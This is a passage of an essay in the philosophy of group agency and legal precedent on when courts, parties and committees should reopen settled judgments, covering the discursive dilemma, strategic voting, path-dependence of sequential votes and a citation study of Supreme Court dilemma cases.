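# When a group should reopen its settled judgments and when it should defer to them

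## What a settled group judgment is and what reopening one involves

Courts, political parties, government agencies, medical panels and electorates all make decisions that rest on their earlier judgments. Some of those judgments are wrong, and a group that never reconsiders them carries its mistakes forward. But reconsidering can disrupt other decisions, and other people's plans, that already depend on the old answer. Work on this problem comes from the philosophy of group agency, which studies how organised groups can hold views and act on them, and from the legal theory of precedent, which asks why a court should follow its earlier rulings.

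Individuals have the problem only in a mild form. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out, a person who doubts an old decision normally just thinks it through again. Her earlier decision gives her no reason to decide the same way now, unless somebody has come to rely on it. Institutions often let an earlier decision constrain a later one whether or not they still think it correct, which is odd on its face and needs a justification.

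### Group agents and their judgments

A group agent is an organised group that forms judgments and aims and acts on them. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says that any agent must have states that represent how things are (beliefs), states that specify how things should be (goals), and the ability to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. Firms, churches, courts with several judges and nation states qualify. Pedestrians on a street do not, and neither do workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents. Philip Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) gives another example of people who act together without being a group agent. Strangers on a beach may form a human chain to save a drowning child, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would do about a child on a crumbling cliff.

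A settled judgment is a yes-or-no view that a group has adopted by its own procedure and now treats as a basis for further decisions. A person can be fairly sure that a bridge is safe, but a group holds its beliefs as on-off judgments, as Pettit (2003) observes in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. A settled judgment can be false. Friedman (2017) notes in *Inquiry and Belief* that people sometimes settle a question for themselves and miss the right answer, and committees do too.

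### Three judges and a contract

Judgments support one another. A premise is a judgment that supports others, and a conclusion is a judgment that a group derives from such support. The standard example of what can go wrong between them comes from two legal scholars, Kornhauser and Sager, who return to it in *The Many as One*. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his conduct breached it. The judges vote like this:

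| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judge A thinks the contract is valid but sees no breach. Judge B sees a breach of the alleged contract but thinks the contract is invalid. Judge C thinks the contract is valid and was breached. Each judge's reasoning is consistent, yet the majority answers are "valid", "breach" and "not liable", a combination that the law rules out. This happens because a different majority supports each premise, and only Judge C belongs to both.

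The defendant loses if the court votes on the premises and applies the law to the results, but he wins if it votes only on liability. Pettit calls this general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can let each of its views follow its members' votes, or it can make sure that its views are consistent, but it cannot count on doing both.

The three majority answers conflict with the legal rule even if none of them is labelled a premise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* points out. The labels matter when the group must decide which answer to give up. Kornhauser and Sager distrust any general rule for that decision, because people are often surer of a conclusion than of the reasons they would offer for it. Kornhauser and Sager also report Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz's result that if each judge is equally likely to be right on each issue,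 neither way of voting is always better at reaching the truth. So the votes in the table show that at least one of the three majority answers is false, but not which one.

### How a record builds up

A court often considers the linked questions in one sitting. Most groups take up one matter at a time, and their members may support the same position for different reasons, so nobody ever sets out premises. Pettit shows that these groups also face the dilemma, but later.

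If the three votes are spread over a year, the court might rule in January that the contract is valid, with Judges A and C in the majority, and in June that the conduct was a breach, with Judges B and C in the majority. When it considers in September whether the defendant is liable, its earlier rulings imply that he is, but two of the three judges think he is not. No judge has left the bench, changed her mind or learned anything new. Turnover and new evidence presumably make such conflicts more frequent. Even without them, a conflict becomes more likely as the record grows, because a longer record implies answers to more future questions. Pettit concludes that any group with a lasting purpose will eventually face such a conflict.

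The court can now follow the record and find the defendant liable, against the view of two of its judges. It can revise part of the record, by withdrawing either the January ruling or the June one. Or it can let all three majority votes stand and live with the inconsistency, openly or by keeping quiet about it. (Requiring unanimity would prevent the clash, at the price of leaving the group with no answer to many pressing questions.)

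Some groups always let the earlier judgment prevail, a rule called priority to the past. This guarantees consistency, but the outcome may depend on the order in which the group considers the questions, as List showed formally in *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions*. For example, if the court had voted on liability in January, the defendant would have won.

Pettit describes a more flexible procedure, the straw vote, in *Five elements of group agency*. The members vote on a question and check the result against their earlier votes. If it fits, they adopt it. If it does not, they identify the smallest set of jointly inconsistent votes and discuss whether to drop the new vote or an old one. For the court, that set consists of its answers on validity, breach and liability, so it reopens all three but leaves its rulings on unrelated matters in place. If no one will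 give up a vote, the inconsistency remains, and the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

### Reopening, reversing, narrowing

A group reopens a settled judgment when it treats the question as undecided again. It may go back over the evidence and confirm what it thought before, so reopening a judgment is different from reversing it, which means adopting the opposite answer.

A group can also reverse itself without reopening anything. Kornhauser and Sager imagine a legislature that passes a statute that is justified only if some claim is true, and later passes another that is justified only if the same claim is false. The legislature never voted on whether the second statute repealed the first.

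Narrowing keeps the earlier judgment but shrinks the range of cases it governs. Lawyers call its usual form distinguishing, which *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) illustrates with two invented cases. In the first, an airline refuses to carry a passenger's pet crocodile, which is on a leash or in a cage. A court finds no discrimination, because the animal was a safety or hygiene risk. In the second, an airline refuses a dog that is also restrained and also a risk, but is the passenger's assistance animal. The second court may find for the passenger on the ground that the dog was an assistance animal, since the first case involved no such fact, but not on the ground that the dog was on a leash. The first court knew the crocodile was restrained and still ruled for the airline, so relying on the leash now would amount to declaring that ruling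 mistaken.

The difference affects who has standing to reopen a settled judgment, meaning the authority to put it back before the group. In the common-law systems of England and the United States, a lower court may distinguish a higher court's ruling but cannot overrule it.

Mullins also describes a more questionable kind of narrowing, in which a later court finds a fact in the old case that the earlier court did not rely on and treats the ruling as having depended on it. For example, a later court might decide that the crocodile ruling depended on the animal being a reptile. Mullins classes this as a constrained form of overruling. That seems right, because if later courts could do it without limit, the earlier court's reasons would no longer bind them.

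A group may also keep a judgment but replace the reason for it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, as Kornhauser and Sager read him, treats this as part of a judge's ordinary work. His ideal judge looks for the principle that best fits the outcomes of past cases, whatever reasons the courts gave at the time. The parties to the old case will notice no change, but later litigants may, because a new reason can have different implications for their cases.

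### Judgments and promises

Whether a judgment is correct depends on something outside the people who make it. Kornhauser and Sager contrast judgments with preferences. Three friends who vote on where to have dinner need not defend their tastes, and if they choose differently next week, nobody was mistaken the first time. But the judgment that a contract is valid can be false, and a court that discovers this no longer has a reason to hold it.

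A promise is neither true nor false, and it can bind even if making it was unwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes promissory obligations as ones that people seem to create by an act of will and owe only to those they have promised. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, adds that a promise works partly by excluding some considerations. Someone who has promised to go on holiday with a friend should not even consider a better invitation that comes later, though an injury would still count as a reason not to go. Owens also agrees with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that a person can have an obligation to do something that, on reflection, she ought not to do.

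Groups make both judgments and promises, and *Five elements of group agency* distinguishes them as avowals and pledges. A group that avows a view can't later excuse itself by saying it misread its own mind, because its official statement is what makes the view its own, but it can still say it has changed its mind. A group that pledges to do something can use neither excuse.

A city council might declare a bridge safe and also promise local traders to keep it open for five years. If an engineer then reports a crack, that is reason enough to reopen the judgment that the bridge is safe. But the promise still stands if keeping it turns out to cost more than the council expected. The traders can release the council from the promise, or the council may have strong enough reasons to break it, though it may still owe them an apology. It can be hard to tell whether a statement is a judgment or a promise.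 For example, a party that says it will not raise taxes may be stating its view of what the economy needs, or it may be making a promise.

### Reasons to defer

One reason for a group to keep a judgment that most of its members now reject is that those who made it may have been better informed. They may have had more time, heard fuller argument or seen evidence that has since disappeared. The present majority therefore has reason to distrust its doubts. This reason weakens once the group has examined the question at least as thoroughly as its predecessors did, and it does not apply if the group knows the judgment is false.

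People sign leases, train for professions and make investments on the assumption that a judgment will stand. Their stake in its standing is called a reliance interest, and it can give the group a reason to keep the judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a circularity in this reasoning in its discussion of precedent. Only legitimate expectations count, and an expectation that a group will stick to its decisions is legitimate only if the group has independent reasons to do so or an established practice of doing so. A supplier that receives a stationery order from a company in January may hope for more orders but has no claim to them. An established practice can't justify itself either, because the group could announce tomorrow that it will decide every matter afresh.

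Predictability avoids the circle because people benefit from being able to foresee an institution's decisions and plan around them, even before anyone has relied on those decisions. But the harm a bad judgment does can outweigh this benefit, so predictability supports only a presumption in favor of deferring to settled judgments.

The remaining reason to let a settled judgment stand is credibility, since people tend not to believe a group that keeps changing its mind. Pettit makes this central to his account of why groups must often stand by past commitments. But it is a much stronger reason to avoid frequent reversals than to avoid any single one. A group that has rarely changed its mind can admit a mistake without losing much credibility, and may even gain trust by doing so.

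Courts have built the doctrine of stare decisis around considerations like these. Under it, a court keeps to its earlier rulings unless it has a special reason to depart from them. Lawyers often defend the doctrine on grounds of equal treatment as well. That argument has real force where the law allowed more than one acceptable answer and the first court picked one, but it is weaker where the first court was wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, "Equality does not demand the repetition of mistakes." If one litigant lost a case that he should have won, the next litigant does not deserve to lose too.

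### Correcting an error and suiting oneself

A group that changes its answer may be making an error correction or an opportunistic reversal. In an error correction, the group changes its answer because the earlier judgment was mistaken, on grounds that would count no matter who gained from the change. An opportunistic reversal suits those now in control and rests on grounds they would reject if the change went against them. Both definitions depend on what people would have accepted in circumstances that did not arise, which outsiders cannot observe. Outsiders see a new vote and a statement that the group has changed its mind. Groups can always easily give that excuse, as *Five elements of group agency* notes about individuals.

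The need for consistency does not show whether a majority is reopening a judgment to correct a mistake or to get a result it prefers. In the contract case, withdrawing either the ruling on validity or the ruling on breach restores consistency, so a majority with future contracts in mind can withdraw whichever it likes less and truthfully say that it had to give up something. Timing is a poor guide as well. A reversal that follows a change of membership looks suspicious, but newcomers have no stake in defending the old judgment, so they are also well placed to notice that it was wrong. Members of a majority may also have different motives. One judge may be correcting what she sincerely takes to be a mistake, while the colleague whose vote she needs mainly wants the other side to lose. A single reversal therefore seldom gives an outsider enough evidence to judge the majority's motives. Better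 evidence comes from other cases, where an outsider can check whether the same people apply the ground they now give when it leads to a result they dislike.

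## A party that promised not to raise taxes

Pettit's own example of a group at odds with its record is a political party, which he gives three members to keep things simple. In March the party announces, after a majority vote, that it will not raise taxes if it gets into government. In June it announces, after another vote, that it will increase defense spending. In September it must decide whether to increase spending in other areas too. The members vote like this:

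| | Raise taxes? (March) | Spend more on defense? (June) | Spend more on other things? (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member's budget balances. A would pay for more defense by cutting other programs, B would pay for more spending on other programs by cutting defense, and C would raise taxes and spend more on both. But as in the contract case, a different pair of members forms the majority on each question, so the party votes to spend more on both without raising taxes, and its budget does not balance.

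The three announcements conflict only if the party has ruled out borrowing the money or counting on economic growth to supply it, an assumption Pettit leaves unstated. So a group that seems to have contradicted itself should first check whether the contradiction depends on something it never voted on. If the party has never taken a view on borrowing, it can decide to borrow in September without going back on what it announced in March and June, though borrowing might be a bad idea.

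Pettit's argument is about what the party's votes commit it to if it wants people to take it seriously. It does not depend on whether the March announcement was also a promise to voters, or on whether anyone has relied on the votes.

### How the record comes to bind

Pettit argues in nine steps that the party can't simply vote as it likes in September:

1. People who pursue a common purpose together must endorse judgments about how to act, for example about which means will work best.
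2. They usually have to discuss these judgments explicitly, unlike a tug-of-war team, so the group builds up a record of them.
3. The record constrains later decisions, because in some new cases only one answer is consistent with it.
4. So the group will at times have to choose between following its members' present views and staying consistent.
5. A group that tolerates inconsistency will not promote its purpose effectively or credibly, since actions that rest on conflicting judgments cannot all advance the same purpose.
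6. The group needs to be effective and to look effective, or it will lose its hold on its members and the respect of outsiders.
7. So it must make its judgments consistent at the level of the group, even if this means overriding a majority on some question.
8. If it always did so by giving up past judgments, nobody could take it seriously.
9. So it must not revise its past judgments automatically, and it must show that they are robust enough to guide it frequently.

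Pettit says that contradictory announcements would make the party a laughing-stock among its followers and in the electorate. He allows that it may occasionally revoke an earlier judgment to keep a new one that a majority supports. But if it did this routinely, it would also become a laughing-stock.

Pettit does not hold every collection of people to this standard. An opinion poll might find that the public wants lower taxes, more defense spending and more spending on everything else. That would be no reason to criticize the public, since each person polled may have a consistent view, and nobody expects the public to check its answers against one another. The public also has no settled judgment to reopen, because it has only answered pollsters. A party is open to criticism when its announcements conflict, because it asks people to treat them as a guide to what it will do.

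How much pressure a party feels to be consistent is an empirical question, but Pettit relies on an example rather than evidence. Parties have surely won elections on inconsistent programs, so his claim about credibility looks weaker than his claim about effectiveness. A party in opposition can put off choosing between its conflicting announcements for years. Once in government, its finance minister has to write a budget that departs from one of them, whether or not the party has decided which.

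### From "not always" to "usually"

Pettit shows that a group can't always resolve conflicts by giving up its earlier judgments, so it must sometimes keep one that most members would now like to drop. His last step, that past judgments must frequently guide the group, is a stronger claim and doesn't follow from this. If a party gave up its earlier judgment in four or even six conflicts out of ten, it would still sometimes keep it, and Pettit doesn't show that the party would lose its credibility.

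There is a better argument for his conclusion than the one he gives. Suppose everyone knows that the party drops any past judgment as soon as a majority finds it inconvenient. Voters can then learn from the March announcement only that a majority opposed higher taxes in March, which a poll of the members would also have shown. An announcement is worth more than a poll only if the party will sometimes stick to it when a majority would rather not, and the more reliably the party does so, the more the announcement is worth. This supports a presumption in favor of the record, but it also suggests that the presumption should be stronger for some judgments than for others. A party that wants businesses to plan around its tax policy needs to stick to that policy more closely than to its views on how to run its annual conference.

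Pettit's requirement concerns how often a group revises its judgments over many decisions, but in September the party has to make just one. Even if it ought to keep its earlier judgments in eight conflicts out of ten, it still needs to know whether this is one of the eight. Routine revision may well be ruinous, as Pettit argues, but a group cannot work out from this which judgments to revise. A party could meet his requirement perfectly while revising its soundest judgments and keeping its worst.

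Counting votes does not help either. The party can restore consistency by refusing the other spending, by raising taxes or by cutting defense, but each of these overrides a majority of two to one. Each also gives the party exactly one member's program. Refusing the other spending gives it A's, raising taxes gives it C's, and cutting defense gives it B's. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021), a critique of the view that groups are agents, describes a procedure in which the group adopts whichever consistent set of answers is closest to the members' votes. Here that procedure produces a three-way tie. Each set scores one point for every answer on which a member's vote differs from it, and the lowest score wins. A's program matches A's own votes and differs from B's on two answers and from C's on two, so it scores four. B's and C's programs also score four, and every other consistent program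 scores five or more.

In other cases the members' votes do give a reason to look at the record again. Pettit describes a company owned by its workers, who must decide whether to give up a pay raise to fund protection against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers rejects a different condition, so every condition has a two-to-one majority, but all three oppose giving up the raise. If they had settled the conditions at earlier meetings, their record would now commit them to a sacrifice that none of them thinks they should make. Pettit accepts that a group can hold a view that all its members reject. Still, every worker here believes the group got one of the conditions wrong, and that seems a good reason to reopen them, even though the workers disagree about which one it was.

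Pettit's argument also leaves aside whether the earlier judgments are true. Conflicting judgments hinder a group because they can't all guide it toward its purpose, but a false judgment can hinder it just as much. Suppose the party ruled out a tax increase because it expected revenue to grow, and revenue has since fallen. If it keeps to the March judgment, it will be consistent but ineffective. Pettit argues for consistency because a group needs to be effective, but that same need can also be a reason to reopen a judgment.

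### Feedback and the straw vote

Members can't choose what to revise until they know there is a conflict, and none of them can discover it by examining their own opinions, because each member's opinions are consistent. Pettit (2007) and List and Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), therefore think members need feedback on what the group already holds. Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency* (2019), explains this feedback as information about how everyone has voted. It lets each member see the majority's judgments as a whole and change a vote to make the group's judgments consistent.

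The party uses this feedback by taking a straw vote. In September its members vote provisionally on other spending, two to one in favor. Before announcing the result, the party compares it with the earlier votes. The result is compatible with the March vote alone, since the party could cut defense, and with the June vote alone, since the party could raise taxes, but it conflicts with the two together. The members then discuss which of the three judgments to give up. They can drop the new one and hold other spending down, which leaves the earlier judgments in place, or they can vote again on taxes or defense. The party adopts the September result only if its judgments end up consistent.

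Because every majority is two to one, any of the three members could end the deadlock by changing one vote, and would still have a consistent set of views. If B accepts a tax increase, the party gets C's program, and if C gives up the extra defense spending, it gets B's. But this also gives each member a reason to wait for one of the others to change.

A rule that gave priority to the past would always favor the older judgments. The straw vote leaves the choice to the members, so they can respond to reasons that no rule could list in advance. Suppose the price of the new defense equipment has doubled since June. This counts against the June judgment whichever other programs a member likes, so the party can reopen it as a possible error. But if the only change since June is that some members have found other uses for the money, those members should have to explain what was wrong with the judgment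 when the party made it.

The straw vote also misses some errors, because members revisit an old judgment only when a new vote conflicts with it. If B had shared A's opposition to other spending, the September vote would have been consistent with the record, and members would not have re-examined a March judgment based on a bad forecast. To catch such mistakes, a group needs another way to reopen a question, for instance when new evidence arrives.

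### Voting with September in mind

So far the members have voted for what they believe, but Moen argues that they often have reason not to. In *Eliminating Group Agency* he imagines a committee of three that will give a candidate tenure if and only if the candidate is both a good researcher and a good teacher. A thinks the candidate is both. B thinks the candidate is a good researcher but a poor teacher, and C thinks the opposite. If the committee votes on each quality separately and lets the results decide tenure, honest votes lead to tenure, which B and C both oppose. So B has a reason to vote against the candidate on research, and C on teaching.

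Moen then compares two voting rules, one where the committee votes on the two qualities and one where it votes directly on tenure. If B and C care mainly about the outcome, the candidate is denied tenure under both rules. If they care mainly about the committee's view of the two qualities, the candidate gets tenure under both, because B and C will then misreport their views on tenure instead. The result therefore depends on what the members want, not on the rule. Moen concludes that we should explain what groups do by looking at their members and stop treating groups as agents.

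Such votes can leave a false record, which is a problem for a group that must later decide what to reopen. The candidate fails, as two of the three members wanted. But if both B and C misreport their views, the committee also records that the candidate is a poor researcher and a poor teacher, neither of which a majority believes. If the candidate later asks the same committee for research leave, it will start from a judgment that most of its members never held.

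Members face the same temptation in the tax case. Suppose the party always keeps to its record, and B and C foresee the September vote. If they vote honestly in March and June, the record will block the other spending that they both want. B could prevent this by voting for a tax increase in March despite opposing one, and C could prevent it by voting against the defense increase in June despite favoring it. Either way, the party would acquire a settled judgment that most of its members did not hold. Earlier voters may have been better informed, but this would be a weak reason to defer to them, since some of them did not believe what they voted for.

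Moen thinks the straw vote does not remove the temptation, because he sees such deliberation as strategic bargaining between the members. He also doubts that feedback makes people honest. In *Redundant Group Agency* he describes a party whose three members all believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose policies to reduce emissions, so they vote that emissions do not cause warming, to keep the party from committing to those policies. They might do this even after learning that honest votes would block the policies, since the false vote protects them if a colleague changes sides or has lied.

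This example is weaker than the tenure case. The two members also reject the claim that the party should support the policies if emissions cause warming, and their honest votes on that claim already block the policies. Voting falsely on the science makes that result slightly more secure, but it means their party must deny something all its members believe whenever it debates energy or flooding. Members who worry about becoming a laughing-stock may well decide that the extra security isn't worth it.

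Moen reports that List and Pettit propose two remedies for strategic voting. One is a voting procedure under which nobody gains by lying. The group must decide each question independently of the others, and extra support for a claim must never lead the group to reject it. This works if the questions members care about are independent of one another, but the party's questions are not. The other remedy is to persuade members to care more about the reasons and less about the result, which might be possible in a society where people earn esteem by thinking in terms of what "we" should do. According to Moen, List and Pettit admit that it is hard to see how to achieve this, and he concludes that their account relies on idealized members.

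A better reply is that a record built up over months is harder to manipulate, because a strategic voter has to know what will come up and how others will vote. Moen assumes that members know how many others will vote for and against each claim, which is plausible for a tenure committee that takes all its votes in one afternoon. But in March, B may not know that other spending will come up in September, let alone how the June vote on defense will go. By September, everyone knows the record and can see which old judgment stands in their way, so the risk of manipulation is greatest when the group decides what to reopen.

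The party can therefore reasonably ask more of a member who wants to reopen a judgment than of one who casts an ordinary vote. For example, if B wants to reopen the tax question, the party could require B to say what was wrong with the March decision apart from its effect on the September decision. B might invent a reason, but the other members can hold B to it later, when it supports a program that B dislikes.

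Moen's larger claim, that groups are not agents, matters less here because voters and businesses will plan around the party's announcements however the members arrived at them.

### Premises that no majority backed

Another objection concerns which judgments belong to the group. When A and C voted for more defense spending in June, A may have wanted to protect jobs while C wanted to deter an enemy. The party has settled on the spending, but it is much less clear that it has settled on either reason. Daniel Chen and his co-authors study a similar question about the US Supreme Court in *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*.

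A majority of justices can agree on an outcome and on a general reason for it, but split over why that reason holds. Something like this happened in the Tidewater case of 1949. Two groups of justices, with five votes between them, upheld a law that let residents of the District of Columbia sue people from Maryland in federal court, but they didn't agree on why Congress could pass it. The legal scholars David Post and Steven Salop found that some later courts followed the outcome of the case while others followed the votes on the separate issues.

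Chen and his co-authors argue that if the Court had a mind of its own, later judges would credit it with a complete line of reasoning and treat the premises that only a minority backed as no less authoritative than the reason a majority backed. If the Court's views are simply those of most of its members, the majority-backed reason should carry more weight.

The researchers read 146 decisions that an earlier study had identified as dilemmas and found five with the right structure. They used OpenAI's language model o3 to search for more and checked its suggestions by hand, which brought the total to 16. The citation database did not yet fully cover two recent cases, so they analyzed 14. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5, coded later courts' references to each holding as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers dropped the neutral references and averaged the rest to give each holding a score.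 Within each case, they compared the score of the majority-backed reason with the scores of the premises in the plurality opinion, which announced the Court's decision, and the concurrence, which reached the same result by another route. Because the holdings come from the same case, differences in subject, date and judges can't explain the results.

| Majority-backed reason compared with | Median difference in score | Cases higher / lower / tied |
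|---|---|---|
| Plurality's premise | +0.034 | 9 / 3 / 2 |
| Concurrence's premise | +0.030 | 11 / 2 / 1 |

Later courts cited the majority-backed reason slightly more favorably than the plurality's premise or the concurrence's. If there were no real difference, results at least this lopsided would occur about 4% of the time for the plurality's premise and about 1% of the time for the concurrence's. The evidence that the majority-backed reason tends to beat both premises is weaker. It did so in only 7 of the 14 cases. A joint test that looks only at the direction of each difference gives a p-value of 0.073, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and counting ties against the hypothesis raises it to 0.212.

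The typical difference is also small. If a positive citation counts as one and a negative citation as minus one, a difference of 0.034 equals fewer than two citations in a hundred switching from negative to positive. Individual cases vary far more. In *Shady Grove v. Allstate*, the plurality's premise scored 0.200 higher than the majority-backed reason, while in *Burnham v. Superior Court*, the majority-backed reason scored 0.288 higher than the concurrence's premise.

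A sample of 14 can reveal a large, steady difference, but it can't reliably distinguish a small one from none. The 95 percent confidence interval for how often the majority-backed reason beats both premises runs from about 27 to 73 percent, so that reason might usually beat them or usually fail to. Because the sample is so small, the weak joint result also doesn't show that later courts treat all the holdings alike. The researchers report no comparison between GPT-5's coding and human readers' coding, and with differences this small, even a slight coding bias could matter.

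*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* nevertheless concludes that the Court's views may well reduce to those of its members. The evidence is not strong enough to support this. Judges can cite an argument with approval without regarding it as the Court's own, so favorable citations are an imperfect measure of what they attribute to the Court. Pettit could also reply that a group's judgments are the ones it adopts by its own procedure. If the procedure requires five votes, a premise with fewer never became the Court's judgment, and later judges who discount it are respecting the Court's rules. But this reply raises a difficulty, because List and Pettit hold that a group must generally avoid gaps in its attitudes to perform well as an agent, and a court that has a rule but no agreed ground for it has such a gap.

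If the group never adopted a premise, a later majority can abandon it without reopening a settled judgment. Deciding what to do with the conclusion is harder if its premises fail. Suppose the defense spending turns out to protect no jobs, and the enemy disarms. A and C have then lost their reasons for voting as they did in June, but the party never adopted either reason, so checking its official judgments will not reveal the problem. Somebody would have to ask A and C whether they would still vote the same way.

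## A committee voting on linked questions

Pettit's party might have reached different judgments if it had voted on its three questions in another order, or if its members had learned something important between votes. A committee of three is enough to show both effects.

Suppose a city asks three engineers whether to close an old suspension bridge. They vote on three judgments: p (the main cable is corroded), "if p then q" (if the cable is corroded, the bridge must close) and q (the bridge must close).

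| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer is consistent. B thinks the city could repair a corroded cable without stopping the traffic, and C thinks the cable is sound. But the majority accepts p and "if p then q" and rejects q, so the committee faces the discursive dilemma. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, use the same pattern of votes in an example about three experts on greenhouse gases and Arctic ice.

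### The same votes in different orders

*A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions* formalizes priority to the past. The group considers its judgments one at a time. The judgment it is now considering is φ, and the set of judgments it has accepted so far is Φ.

- If Φ implies φ, the group accepts φ.
- If Φ implies not-φ, the group accepts not-φ.
- If Φ implies neither, the group follows its present inclination, which for the engineers is the majority vote.

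The engineers' final judgments depend on the order of the questions:

| Order | Vote the committee overrules | Final judgments |
|---|---|---|
| p, then "if p then q", then q | The vote against q | p, if p then q, q |
| q, then p, then "if p then q" | The vote for "if p then q" | p, not "if p then q", not q |
| q, then "if p then q", then p | The vote for p | not p, if p then q, not q |

In the first order, the committee accepts p and "if p then q" by majority vote. These imply q, so it must accept q and recommend closing the bridge, against the view of B and C. In the other two orders it rejects q at the start, and the bridge stays open. The three remaining orders add no new outcomes, because the committee always follows its majority on the first two questions and overrules it on the third, so only the choice of last question matters. As in the party's case, each outcome matches the views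 of exactly one member.

### When order matters

List calls a decision strongly path-dependent if considering the questions in one order leads the group to accept a judgment and considering them in another leads it to accept the opposite. He proves that this happens if and only if the group's inclinations include one consistent set that implies the judgment and another that implies its opposite. The engineers meet this condition because their majority accepts p and "if p then q", which together imply q, and also accepts not-q.

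A single person can have the same problem. List imagines someone who finds each of these claims plausible when he considers it alone:

- Young people should be free to decide their own life plans after school.
- If so, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces youth crime.
- If so, it is justifiable.

If he starts with freedom, he concludes that national service is not justifiable, and he later has to deny that reducing crime would justify it. If he starts with crime, he concludes that national service is justifiable, and he later has to deny that young people should be free to decide. He can fix this by noticing that his opinions conflict and giving one up. The engineers can't, because each engineer's own opinions are already consistent.

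List's second result is that a group can't solve the problem by choosing a better voting rule. Suppose the rule must work for any consistent views the members hold, give every member equal weight and always answer every question. Suppose also that the group's inclination on each judgment depends only on how many members accept it. Then under any such rule, the outcome depends on the order of the questions for at least one combination of votes.

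Each solution gives up one of these demands. The group could let one member decide everything, so that the order wouldn't matter, but then members wouldn't have equal weight. It could instead require more than a bare majority, but this might leave some questions unanswered. With three linked questions, requiring more than two-thirds of members to accept a judgment rules out contradictory outcomes. Three engineers would therefore have to be unanimous, and with the votes above they would answer none of the questions.

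In a committee of nine, the threshold would be seven votes. Suppose seven members accept p, seven accept "if p then q" and only five accept q. If the committee takes q last, it accepts q because the other two judgments imply it. If it takes q first, it reaches no verdict, since neither q nor not-q has seven votes. List calls this weak path-dependence, meaning that the order can affect whether the committee reaches an answer but can no longer lead it to opposite answers.

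The remaining way out is available when the group can line its members up from left to right so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, and because her views are consistent, the group's are too. The three engineers can't line up this way, because each is alone on one question (A on q, B on "if p then q" and C on p) and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends. If C changed her mind and rejected all three judgments, they could line up as A, B, C, and the committee would adopt B's views whatever order it voted in.

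### Who gains from path-dependence

List's third result concerns manipulation. The chair can keep the bridge open by making sure q does not come last. A fixed order takes this power away from the chair, but the members can still cast false votes, as in the tax case. If q always comes last, B can keep the bridge open by voting against p, because the committee's earlier judgments then no longer imply q.

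List also proves that under majority voting, if the members' honest votes would produce the same outcome in every order, no single member can gain by misreporting her views. (He assumes that members never prefer an outcome that is further from their own views on some question and no closer on any other.) This result is of limited use as a check, because a committee can examine only the votes its members cast. With B's false vote, the majority rejects p, and its judgments are consistent and would have come out the same in any order. So a record without conflict does not show that the members voted honestly.

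### Priority to the present

A group could instead follow its latest vote and revise its earlier judgments to fit, a rule that List mentions only briefly and calls priority to the present. If the engineers vote on q last, they reject it, because two of them vote against it. They must then give up either p or "if p then q", and the rule doesn't determine which. Priority to the past avoids this choice, because only the new judgment has to change.

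Priority to the present does not remove path-dependence either. The majority is now sure to prevail only on the last question, so a chair who wants to keep the bridge open should put q last. Pettit's objection to routine revision also applies.

### Is dependence on order a reason to reopen?

Suppose the engineers took q last and recommended closing the bridge. B complains that they would have recommended keeping it open if they had started with q. She is right, but on these votes the same complaint applies whatever order they use. If the complaint were enough to reopen a judgment, the committee would have to reopen whatever it decided next, and it could never finish.

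B can reasonably ask for a justification of the order. List points out that this is unnecessary if every order leads to the same outcome, but crucial if different orders lead to different outcomes. The engineers may have a good justification. They can inspect the cable and calculate what corrosion would do to it, and their answers are reasons for or against closing the bridge. If they had no other way of telling whether the bridge must close, it made sense to take q last. B should then have to show what is wrong with one of those reasons.

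If scheduling alone determined the order of the votes, the fact that a judgment came first is no evidence that it is better supported than a later one. The committee may still have grounds to keep it. List mentions legal rules of precedent, the need for political credibility and the cost of undoing past decisions. These reasons apply whether or not the judgment is correct, and the committee should weigh them with that in mind. If the chair chose the order to get a particular result, the committee has a reason to reopen the judgment, whichever side the chair favored.

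The case for reopening is stronger when the order of voting has led to a result that everyone in the group opposes. List describes a government of three ministers who all oppose raising taxes. They also agree that the government can increase spending on any two of education, health care and defense without raising taxes, but not on all three. Each minister supports a different pair of increases, so each increase has a two-to-one majority. If the ministers vote on spending first, they approve all three increases and must then accept a tax rise they all oppose.

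*Unanimity overruled* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe 2016) studies when sequential majority voting can have this result. In the working paper behind the article, Nehring and colleagues prove that it can happen only if at least four judgments are jointly inconsistent while any three of them would be consistent. It cannot happen to the engineers because their conflict involves only three judgments. Any two majorities in a committee share at least one member, so somebody accepts both p and "if p then q", and she must then accept q. The committee can therefore overrule two of its members on q but never all three.

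The ministers could have avoided the problem by voting on taxes first. But no order fixed in advance will always work, since at another time they might be unanimous about whichever question comes last. It is safer to take a provisional vote on every question and then settle the unanimous ones first. This never leads to a contradiction, because every member holds all the unanimous views.

### Learning that the cable is corroded

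So far the engineers have learned nothing new between votes. Groups often learn something new and must then revise their judgments. The standard theory of such revision goes back to a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Its main idea is that someone who learns something should accept it and otherwise change her beliefs as little as possible.

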